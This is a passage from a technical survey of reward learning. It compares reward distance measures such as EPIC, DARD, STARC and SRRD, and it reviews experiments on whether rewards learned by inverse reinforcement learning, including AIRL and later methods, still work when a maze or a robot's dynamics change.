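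| Reacher, fitted to reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives large distances to two rewards that work well. Policies trained on the true reward scored only 9.6. On Reacher, EPIC ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. Impossible transitions appear to be the cause, because adding them to the training data for the Bouncing Balls reward lowered its EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014.

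DARD gets both rankings right, but the size of the distance is hard to interpret. On Reacher, the distances 0.050 and 0.064 are close, although one policy earns less than half as much as the other. DARD also works badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as Wulfe and colleagues found in the point-mass maze, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

They assume that the dynamics will stay similar after training. Moving a wall violates this assumption, because a step through the wall's old position is impossible in the first maze but possible in the second. If the reward will be used in the second maze, the model therefore has to describe that maze. Even then, a reward network may give arbitrary values to moves that were not in its training data, but any distance this produces reflects a real fault in the reward.

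### Bounds on regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using one reward's optimal policy under the other is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. At any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than K times as often as it occurs under the coverage distribution.

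The bound holds under any dynamics that satisfy this condition, but it is extremely loose. With 49 cells, five actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 12,005. If the only reward is 1 for entering a goal cell and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 270,000 times the distance. The best possible return is 1, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.000004. If coverage is restricted to the 245 moves that one maze allows, K is at most 245, but the bound then applies only to policies that make those moves.

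Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the bound compares regret with the size of the reward, which can be large even when every policy earns nearly the same return. They instead compare regret with the difference between the best and worst returns, and prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret relative to this difference. They also prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when both rank all policies identically under any dynamics.

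Their alternative, standardised reward comparison (STARC), is a family of distances. One version starts from a fixed policy π, such as the random policy, and replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

This is the advantage of the action if the agent follows π afterwards. Using the advantage removes shaping and also the arbitrary division of an action's reward among its possible next states, which EPIC leaves in. The method then divides each result by its length and measures the distance between the two scaled results. With Euclidean length, the distance ranges from 0 to 2, twice EPIC's range.

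Skalse and colleagues prove bounds on both sides. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Switching from π₁ to π₂ may lose true return, and the largest such loss satisfies

$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)}\;\le\;U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The constants L and U are positive and depend on the environment and the version of the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

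These guarantees apply to one set of dynamics at a time. In the two-corridor training maze, the learned table of advantages has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, because the two rank all policies identically there. With the dynamics of the changed maze, the distance is about 0.50. This example supports Skalse and colleagues' recommendation to use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. A moderate distance does not rule out total failure, since the learned table's policy earns the lowest possible return in the changed maze.

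Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. A different choice of length raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. STARC tracks regret better than EPIC and DARD, but a correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.

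Distances estimated from samples can be far off. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the actual distance is 0. They think this happens because the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can't cancel out. For the true reward and its exact negative, the estimate was 1.71 and the actual distance is 2.

The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Anyone reporting such a distance should also report the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward. The exact distance for that copy is zero, so its estimate gives a baseline for that environment.

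### When the sample covers few transitions

EPIC and DARD may also need rewards for transitions that nobody has recorded. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting cell and a next cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If the only data are recorded transitions with their rewards, most of the terms in EPIC's averages are missing.

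Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this prevents the shaping from cancelling. They applied random shaping 1,000 times to a constant reward in an environment with eight states. The standard form of one transition should have been the same every time, and it was when the sample included all transitions. With about a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

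Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses more averages. Write m(X, Y) for the average reward of a transition from a state in X to a state in Y, taken over random actions. The standard form is then

$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')={}&R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s',S_1)-m(s,S_2)-\gamma\,m(S_3,S_4)\\&+\gamma\big[m(S_3,S_6)-m(S_2,S_6)\big]+\gamma^2\big[m(S_1,S_5)-m(S_4,S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s' and s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂. The first line resembles EPIC but averages over recorded successors, which leaves some shaping that the other four terms cancel. Most of the terms use ordinary one-step transitions, which a sample is likely to contain. The exceptions are m(S₃, S₆) and m(S₄, S₅), but each overlaps with the other term in its bracket, so some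 of their transitions should be in the sample.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measure leftover shaping by dividing it by an upper limit on the size of the standard form. They prove that the result is at most a third of the ratio of the largest potential to the largest reward for SRRD, two thirds of that ratio for DARD, and the full ratio for EPIC. The proof assumes that hardly any ordinary one-step transitions are missing. The upper limit grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has twice as many as the others, so dividing by this limit may account for part of SRRD's advantage.

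The experiments are more convincing. On a 20 × 20 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. When they sampled few transitions, SRRD came closest to 0. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did hardly any better than raw correlation.

### What a small distance promises

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats choosing a distance as a prerequisite for asking whether a method converges to a good reward. For a learned reward to transfer, its distance from the true reward has to be small over the transitions that policies will make in the new environment. EPIC therefore has to be computed on a distribution that covers those transitions, and STARC has to be computed with the new environment's dynamics. When the distance is small, policies optimal for the learned reward lose little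 true return, although the bounds may be too loose to estimate the loss.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that regret can be high even when the learned reward has a low training error. Suppose that waiting at the goal gives a true reward of 1 per step and waiting in a dead end gives 0. The learned reward is 2 for the dead end and exact everywhere else. If the dead end accounts for one in 10,000 training transitions, the mean squared error is 0.0004. But a policy optimised for the learned reward goes to the dead end and stays there, where it receives no true reward.

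The error is an average over the training data, but optimisation favours the places where the learned reward is highest, which may be where it is most wrong. A reward distance has the same weakness if its coverage comes from the training data, as Mirage showed. The constant K in the EPIC bound accounts for this. A policy that spends all its time in the dead end makes that transition 10,000 times as often as the coverage does, so K is at least 10,000 and the bound is useless.

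Two reward functions can have a distance of 0 and still differ in scale. In the earlier toll example, the distance between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10 for turning left is 0, so anyone who plans to add a penalty to the learned reward has to check its scale separately.

### Comparisons without a true reward

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unknown, but a nonzero distance between two learned rewards still proves that at least one of them is wrong. All the distances above obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two learned rewards is at most the sum of their distances from the true reward. If two random seeds give rewards that are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the true reward.

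Agreement between learned rewards is only weak evidence that they are correct. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards from different methods and data sets, and trusting larger groups more. That is reasonable when the sources of error are independent, but several runs of adversarial IRL on the same demonstrations may share an error by all converging to the log-probability reward.

One can also compare versions of a reward saved during training. In the point-mass maze, the distance from the true reward rose and fell with regret throughout training. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using distances to detect when IRL has converged, which could avoid some policy training, but leave this for future work. Without a true reward, such a test would show only that the reward has stopped changing. It should compare versions many rounds apart, since consecutive ones are close whenever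 the steps are small. It would also miss a reward that keeps growing in scale, so one should plot the size of the weights separately.

Gleave and colleagues suggest approximating the true reward from a limited number of queries when it exists but querying it takes a lot of work, such as when a person has to score each transition. If the approximation is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.1 from the approximation is at most 0.15 from the true one.

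Distances can also show whether a learned reward contains information about the agent that produced the demonstrations. Nyanhongo and colleagues learned rewards from many sets of trajectories by different agents, then used each reward's nearest neighbours to identify its agent. With adversarial IRL on a set of robot manipulation tasks, SRRD identified the right agent 91.8% of the time, compared with 87.1% for EPIC and 85.9% for raw correlation. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. But raw correlation was often not far behind, and an incorrect reward can still contain enough information to identify its agent. The log-probability reward probably would, since it fully describes the agent's behaviour.

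### Which distance to use

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures of reward error by strictness. The weakest checks only whether the best action under the learned reward is also good under the true one. A stronger measure compares the probabilities of all actions under a noisy policy, and the strongest compares the rewards or action values directly. If the reward will be used once, in a known maze, regret in that maze is enough. The distances in this section make more sense when the reward will be reused.

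| Situation | Distance | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Small environment, new dynamics known | STARC, computed exactly with the new dynamics | Repeat for each new environment |
| New dynamics unknown, reward reliable for any transition | EPIC with broad coverage | Check that the result is similar under several coverage distributions |
| Neural reward, with a good model of the new dynamics | DARD | Unreliable when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards |
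| Only recorded transitions and their rewards | SRRD | Tells nothing about moves outside the record |
| Large simulator | STARC, estimated from samples | Use for ranking, and include a shaped copy of the true reward |

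## Testing a reward learned in one maze in a different maze

A reward distance can indicate that a learned reward will fail in a new maze, but the direct test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it in that maze. Fu and colleagues ran this test in the paper that introduced AIRL, their version of adversarial IRL. Several later papers reuse their maze, which has a movable wall, and report very different results for AIRL.

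### How AIRL separates the reward from the maze

AIRL splits the classifier's learned function f into a reward g and a shaping term with potential h:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

After training, the user keeps g and discards h, which is meant to capture whatever is specific to the training maze, such as which corridor was open. If the outcome of each move is certain and the earlier conditions for state-only rewards hold, Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

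In the two-corridor maze, suppose that being in G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the values in the training maze are 1 for G, 0.9 for L, 0.81 for S and 0.729 for R. If g is the true reward and h equals these values, f is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for going left from S and 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154 for going right, so the classifier can match the expert's preference for going left. The −0.154 comes entirely from h, so discarding h leaves a reward of 1 in G and 0 everywhere else. An agent trained on that reward still reaches the goal when the open corridor changes. However, if g may depend on the action, g can contain the −0.154 itself while h stays constant.

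### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent started in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 whenever it acted in state 0. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage function when g could also depend on the action. They then drew a new transition matrix and optimised a policy for each learned reward under it. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

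"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested rewards in a point-mass maze. The gap in the wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. The state-action rewards encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

They also copied a policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a similar classifier but doesn't return a usable reward, into the new maze. It scored −29.9, while policies trained on the true reward score about −7 to −8 in later papers that use this maze, so the old behaviour clearly doesn't work in the new maze. An older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories scored −41.8 with a state-only reward and −40.2 with a state-action reward. These scores are weak evidence about transfer because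 the method also did badly in the original tasks.

A third test changed the agent's body. AIRL learned a state-only reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, and the test robot had two front legs shrunk and disabled. Trained on this reward, the test robot learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, less than half the 315.5 achieved with the true reward, while the copied GAIL policy scored −58.8.

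The wall moves between the two mazes, but the goal stays in the same place. A reward that is high at the goal's coordinates therefore passes the test, even if it would not be high at a goal placed elsewhere. This means the experiment only provides evidence about whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change.

### Later results with a moved wall

AIRL needs a lot of interaction with the environment because it collects fresh trajectories after every policy update. Two later methods reuse old transitions. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, compared one of these methods with AIRL and f-IRL. They also transferred policies from two imitation methods, DAC and OPOLO, to the new maze. Each score is an average over five seeds, and higher is better.

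| Reward or policy | Maze with moved barrier | Robot with legs twice as long | Robot with two short legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| AIRL | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| DAC, copied policy | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| OPOLO, copied policy | −36.0 | −23.5 | −47.2 |

OPIRL came closest to the true reward every time, although its score on the long-legged robot had a standard deviation of 1,434.5. The reward learned by f-IRL was second best on both altered robots but far worse in the maze than copying a policy, so good results under one kind of change may not hold under another.

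In the maze, AIRL's reward also did worse than both copied policies. Hoshino and colleagues attribute the failures of the other IRL methods partly to too few interactions during training. Their results without transfer support this. After a million steps on the ordinary four-legged robot, AIRL's policy scored −44.0, while the expert scored 4,875.1. We can learn little about whether AIRL's rewards transfer from a run that never learned the original task.

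*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the other method that reuses old transitions. It gives the learner the state-only reward directly, without the shaping term or the entropy term in AIRL's usual training reward. This version did best of four in a single-seed comparison. The learner completed the maze with the moved wall, though its performance varied a lot between runs, and it failed on the robot with disabled legs.

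These runs continued training the policy from the original maze. That policy explored little because it had already settled on a route. Letting a trained agent act for up to 100 steps before the learner took over improved the results and made them more consistent. Both choices affect how easily the learner finds the new route, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of policies trained from scratch.

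Diwan and colleagues provide the most informative version of the test because they report three scores for each reward: one for the policy trained alongside it, one for a fresh policy in the same maze, and one for a fresh policy in a flipped maze. A score of 1 matches the expert's performance. NEAR, one of their baselines, fits a fixed reward to the demonstrations before any policy training.

| Method | Original policy, training maze | Fresh policy, training maze | Fresh policy, flipped maze |
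|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Region IRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| NEAR | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Trust Region IRL lost almost nothing when the maze changed. NEAR lost nothing, but its reward was already poor in the training maze. AIRL had already lost 0.65 in the training maze and lost another 0.29 in the flipped maze, which left it with an average score of 0.06. The standard deviation was 0.64, so the average is a poor guide to any single run.

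Trust Region IRL's impressive result may not be due entirely to its training method. For these tests, Diwan and colleagues used a variant whose reward is a weighted sum of features, which an encoder computes from quantities chosen in advance. They say that such restrictions can greatly improve the reward and that AIRL can't easily use them. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Comparing all the methods with the same features would show how much of the improvement came from the features.

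Trust Region IRL did less well under other changes. On Half-Cheetah, its reward gave a score of 0.63 in a constant headwind and 0.30 under Martian gravity, compared with 0.16 and −0.10 for AIRL. On the robot with disabled legs, Trust Region IRL scored 0.89 and AIRL 0.42, both higher than the scores of fresh policies on the undamaged robot. The damage can't have improved the rewards, but it also limits the expert, so the expert's performance may be easier to approach on the disabled robot.

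### Why AIRL's scores differ between papers

In the original AIRL paper, agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reliably solved the changed maze, but AIRL did badly in the comparisons by Gleave and colleagues, Hoshino and colleagues, and Diwan and colleagues.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from training in the first maze. AIRL can fail there because it has too few interactions or because the classifier and the policy don't converge, and its frozen reward can fail the retraining test even in that maze. A low score in the second maze could come from any of these problems or from a failure of transfer, so a paper that reports only that score can make AIRL's transfer look worse than it is.

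The form of the reward also matters, because Fu and colleagues expected only the state-only version to transfer. Papers that list "AIRL" without naming the version may have used either.

The end of an episode is a less obvious source of variation. Many implementations give zero reward after the episode ends, while the learned reward may be positive or negative everywhere. Diwan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this can greatly improve the scores of adversarial methods by accident. Suppose the learned reward is −1 in every cell and reaching the goal ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, a five-step route to the goal has a return of −4.1, while wandering forever has a return of −10. The agent therefore goes to the goal as quickly as it can, although the reward contains no information about where the goal is. A constant positive reward would make the agent avoid the goal.

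Diwan and colleagues deal with this by having every method they compare learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes accidental help that AIRL may have had in other papers. Anyone repeating the maze test can check for this effect by training a policy on a constant negative reward. If that policy reaches the goal, reaching the goal is not evidence that the learned reward is good.

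### The choice of policy optimiser

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame some of AIRL's poor transfer results on the algorithm that trains the policy. They compare two common choices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from recent trajectories and, in its basic form, maximises only the return. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored transitions and maximises the return plus an entropy bonus with weight α. SAC imitates the expert better within AIRL, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it leaves traces of the training maze in the reward:

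$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

Here r is the true reward, r′ is the learned one, and Φ is any function of the state. The last term depends on how predictable the expert's action will be in the next cell. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the term is −0.62 if the next cell is a junction where the expert goes either way equally often, and close to zero if the expert's next action is nearly certain. Opening another corridor could make a predictable choice unpredictable, but the learned reward would still reflect how the expert chose before the change.

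The formula assumes that the expert maximised only the return, while the learner also receives an entropy bonus. If both have the same bonus, the last term appears on both sides of the derivation and cancels, which is the case covered by Fu and colleagues' proof. The formula therefore describes a mismatch between the expert's and learner's objectives, and doesn't show that SAC always prevents transfer.

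A more direct reason to be careful with SAC is that it adds its own entropy bonus to AIRL's training reward, which already includes one. Once the learner matches the expert, AIRL's reward is zero for every action, so SAC's bonus pushes the policy towards more random behaviour and away from the expert.

Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC, because SAC explores better. They use this combination in three transfer tests, one with a single barrier that changes sides and two that end in a maze with several barriers. The advice is sensible, because the best algorithm for learning a reward may not be the best one for using it. It also means that AIRL run with SAC is a weak baseline for transfer. Zhang and colleagues list the comparison by Hoshino and colleagues among the papers that used this baseline.

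### A condition on the transition matrix

Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the linked-states condition with a condition on the rank of a matrix. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's choice of action to get a matrix P. They argue that AIRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if the rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, is one less than the number of states and γ is close to 1.

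This condition is not sufficient. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent's only action is to move to the other room. P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour fits any reward. Averaging over actions removes the comparison between them, which is the only information that demonstrations provide.

The rank condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a middle state that leads to itself and to two dead ends, each with probability one third. The states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. If the outcome is due to randomness in the environment, the reward is ambiguous. But if the expert has three actions, each of which always leads to a different one of the three states, matching the expert forces all three states to have the same potential. The reward is then recoverable even though the rank condition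 fails.

The matrix P is the same in both cases, so a test based on P alone can't distinguish them. The test by Rolland and colleagues compares the transition matrices of different actions and gives the right answer in both cases. Zhang and colleagues expect real data to meet their condition almost always, because noise breaks exact linear relationships, but noise of this kind doesn't make a reward identifiable.

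### Transferring a reward that depends on actions

A state-only reward can't express preferences about actions, so *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) proposes DARL, which allows rewards to depend on actions. DARL treats the reward's dependence on the training dynamics as a separate problem from its dependence on the training policy.

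A classifier can store shaping in a state-action reward only if it can infer the next state. DARL tries to remove the information needed for that inference from the classifier's input. Separate encoders compress the state and the action, and the classifier receives only the compressed versions. Another network tries to predict the next state from them. DARL penalizes the encoders when this prediction fits the real next state better than it fits a next state taken from a different transition.

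As a rough calculation for a maze, suppose the agent visits all 49 cells equally often and can reach at most five cells in one step. Knowing its exact cell then provides about 3.3 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the next one, while knowing only whether it is at the goal provides at most 0.14 bits. This suggests the penalty would discourage a table of cell values much more than a simple reward for being at the goal. But it would also discourage a true reward that differs from cell to cell.

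The learned reward depends on the policy because the classifier sees fewer examples of bad behaviour as the learner improves, and may stop classifying it correctly. When Luo and colleagues tested a classifier trained by GAIL on Half-Cheetah, at the end of training it gave higher rewards to data from poor policies than to data from good ones. A new policy starts out poor, so this reward would mislead it from the beginning. DARL therefore saves the classifier every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the saved versions, since the early ones can still identify poor behaviour.

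They tested the rewards on four simulated robots, with gravity chosen at random from 20 values for each trajectory. They scored each learned reward by training a policy on it and calculating the share of policy updates in which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about one half.

DARL scored between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for state-only AIRL and 0.24 to 0.53 for AIRL with action-dependent rewards. Policies trained on DARL's rewards performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. In a test on Half-Cheetah without the penalty, the agent still learned under the original gravity but could not learn when gravity changed, which suggests that the encoders help with transfer.

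DARL was sensitive to the size of the penalty. If the penalty was too small, information about the dynamics stayed in the reward, and if it was too large, it removed information that the reward needed. Choosing the size requires a test of transfer, which is difficult when the new environment isn't available. The experiments changed gravity and not the layout of a maze, so it is still unknown how well DARL works when a wall is moved.

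### New starting points and new goals

A learned reward may also fail when the walls are unchanged but the agent starts somewhere new. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, attribute this to the maximum-entropy objective, which stops updating the reward once the learner matches the expert. Cells that neither the learner nor the expert visits have received almost no training, so the reward there depends on how the model extrapolates. This often produces a band of high reward around the demonstrated routes.

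Suppose the demonstrations follow a corridor along the north wall, and a new agent starts near the goal in the south. With exact planning, the agent might walk up to the corridor and follow the demonstrated route instead of taking the shorter one. If it uses ordinary reinforcement learning, it might find no useful reward near where it starts and never learn where to go.

BC-IRL updates a policy using the current reward and measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's. It then differentiates through the policy update to adjust the reward and reduce that difference. On a simple navigation task and two robot tasks, Szot and colleagues report more than twice the success rate of the baselines in difficult tests of generalisation.

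This objective still doesn't identify the true reward. A policy trained on the log-probability reward also matches the expert perfectly, so that reward can score as well as the true one. BC-IRL's advantage therefore has to come from which kinds of well-fitting reward its training tends to produce.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, found a similar band of high reward in a maze with a shortcut that no demonstration uses and hidden traps that the agent can't leave. GAIL, AIRL and maximum entropy IRL gave high rewards only to places on the demonstrated routes, and their rewards didn't mark the traps.

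TW-CRL gives each state in a successful run a positive label and each state in a failed run a negative one, then fits a reward to the labels. States nearer the end of a run get more weight. With the published settings for this maze (α = 2 and 300 steps), the weight is 0.01 five steps from the end, 0.52 three steps from the end and nearly 1 after that. In effect, the reward is high where successful runs finish and low where failed runs finish, which leaves the agent free to choose its own route.

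Li and colleagues gave each method 35 demonstrations with the goal in a single grid cell. They then trained the methods with the goal in that cell, in one of three cells, or in any of 13 cells. The table shows average returns. SASR is another method that learns from failures, MERIT is another IRL method, and ICRL uses imperfect demonstrations. TD3 is ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

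| Method | One goal cell | Three goal cells | Any goal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TW-CRL | 253.1 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| TD3 | | 168.6 | 168.4 |
| SASR | 196.3 | 150.8 | 122.8 |
| AIRL | 160.2 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| GAIL | 159.1 | 59.8 | 55.3 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 129.7 | 73.2 | 49.8 |
| ICRL | 108.1 | 39.6 | 90.1 |
| MERIT | 51.2 | 96.4 | 67.9 |

The table omits the published TD3 result for one goal cell because it is identical to SASR's, including the standard deviation, and is probably a copying error.

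TW-CRL lost only 13% of its return when the goal could be anywhere, while AIRL lost 64%. But TW-CRL keeps collecting runs with the new goals, labels them as successes or failures, and updates the reward. This gives it information about the new task that a reward learned only from the original demonstrations would lack. The result shows that TW-CRL adapts well when somebody can tell which runs succeeded, but it doesn't test a frozen reward.

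The classifiers in AIRL and GAIL still treat the old demonstrations as correct, so they can penalise a learner for walking to a new goal. This may explain why TD3, which learns without demonstrations, did much better than either of them with three or more possible goal cells.

### When the test makes a reward look better than it is

A learned reward can also pass a transfer test for the wrong reason. Suppose the goal is in the north-east corner of every training maze, and the reward has one feature for the goal and another for that corner. The two features always occur together, so only the sum of their weights affects the fit. The weights also have the same gradient, so they stay equal if they both start at zero and have the same penalty. If training brings their sum to 1, each weight is 0.5.

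Suppose the goal is now 10 steps from the start, the corner is 5 steps away, and the agent earns the reward once, on arrival, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, walking to the corner is worth 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.30, and walking to the goal is worth 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.17. The agent goes to the corner and earns no true reward. If the distances are swapped, the agent goes to the goal and the same learned reward passes the test. One successful run in one new maze is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is specific to the goal.

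A useful test has to separate the goal from its usual corner, for example by keeping the walls and moving the goal, with the corner sometimes nearer and sometimes further away. Adding more mazes with the goal in the same corner would not help, however different their walls were.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed a similar confusion in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner anyway. The reward was correct but the policy had learned the wrong cue, so this wasn't a failure of IRL. Further training with the cheese in other places could correct such a policy, but if a learned reward contains the wrong cue, further training on it would reinforce the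 mistake.

Elapsed time can also be a misleading cue. In 2020, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to safety research, began a project on Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. They learned a reward from trajectories ranked by quality and found that it mostly tracked elapsed time. They never finished the project, so this finding is preliminary. But it is plausible for any game in which better players survive longer, because a fixed reward per step would rank most trajectories correctly. Testing on new levels wouldn't reveal the problem if better players still survived longer. Comparing the results with those of a policy trained on a fixed reward per step would show whether the learned reward had added anything.

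## Collecting demonstrations in several environments

Most of the rewards in the maze tests were learned from demonstrations in a single maze, so the training data could not show how those rewards would fail in another. Demonstrations from a second maze can reveal such failures. If the expert wants the same thing in both mazes, one reward must explain the expert's choices in both, and many rewards that fit one maze perfectly cannot.

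### What a second maze reveals

In the two-corridor example, suppose the expert also demonstrates the task in the changed maze, where only R leads to the goal. The learned table of advantages predicts that the expert will go left and push against the wall. The expert goes right instead, which rules out the table.

The formula for the complete set of rewards implies that demonstrations in one environment don't reveal a change to the reward if the change equals v(s) − γE[v(s')] for some function v. The expected value depends on the dynamics, so each environment has its own set of such changes. Demonstrations in two environments fail to reveal a change only if it belongs to both sets, possibly with a different v in each.

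For a soft-optimal expert whose degree of randomness is known, demonstrations in the first maze leave three numbers in the reward undetermined, one each for S, L and R. Adding the second maze removes two of them. We can still add any amount x to the reward for both moves out of S, as long as we subtract 0.9x from the reward for both moves back into S. Each return to S then lowers the total by 0.9x, and the next move out adds x one step later, which is discounted to 0.9x, so the two changes cancel. We can't determine x from either maze because the junction works the same way in both.

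If both far ends are open in the next maze, the rewards that depend on x still cancel, and the learned reward works for any x. But if a new wall stops the agent from going back from L to S and x is −1, the learned reward is 0.9 for every push against that wall. Pushing forever is then worth 9, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

### When two environments are enough

Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two experts determine the reward up to a constant:

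$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

Here T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the transition matrices for action a in the two environments, and |S| is the number of states. The columns correspond to two unknown value functions, one per environment, and each row corresponds to a state and action for which both functions must imply the same reward. The required rank is one less than the number of columns because demonstrations can't reveal a constant added to every reward. With 49 cells and five actions, the matrix has 245 rows and 98 columns, so the required rank is 97.

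The condition is often easy to meet. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 cells, two environments were enough, even though they differed only in how often the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell (noise levels of 0.4 and 0.2). Rolland and colleagues recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. When only the discount factor differs, the requirement is the rank test for a state-only reward, even though the reward may now depend on actions. The grid passed this test too. However, the method requires knowing both discount factors, which usually have to be guessed outside a simulation.

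Rolland and colleagues prove that, when the dynamics are estimated, the true dynamics meet the condition if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is large enough relative to the estimation error. With five actions and γ = 0.9, that singular value must be more than about 2.85 times the largest error in any action's transition matrix.

Demonstrations from any number of environments cannot fully identify the reward if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A bonus for every windy hour adds the same expected total whatever the agent does, so it never affects the agent's choices. The bonus also does no harm in a new environment, as long as the agent still has no control over the wind. A learned reward can therefore transfer without being fully identified.

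Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for this purpose. Two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits both experts also gives the optimal policy in the third. Adding the third environment to the matrix adds |S| columns, and the condition holds exactly when its rank also rises by |S|, which means a third expert would reveal nothing new about the reward. In the two-corridor example, the condition holds for the maze with both far ends open and fails for the one with the blocked return.

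One experiment used a windy grid with 400 states, each combining a cell and a wind direction. Demonstrations from four experts, each acting under a different distribution of winds, were not enough to identify the reward, and adding more experts gave no further information. Even so, a policy trained on the recovered reward under an unseen wind distribution matched the optimal one. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward. The recovered reward still gave the right policy when the random shocks to productivity were more than ten times as large as in training.

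### When the environments are too alike

The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with a finite number of demonstrations, the learned reward can be completely wrong even when the condition holds.

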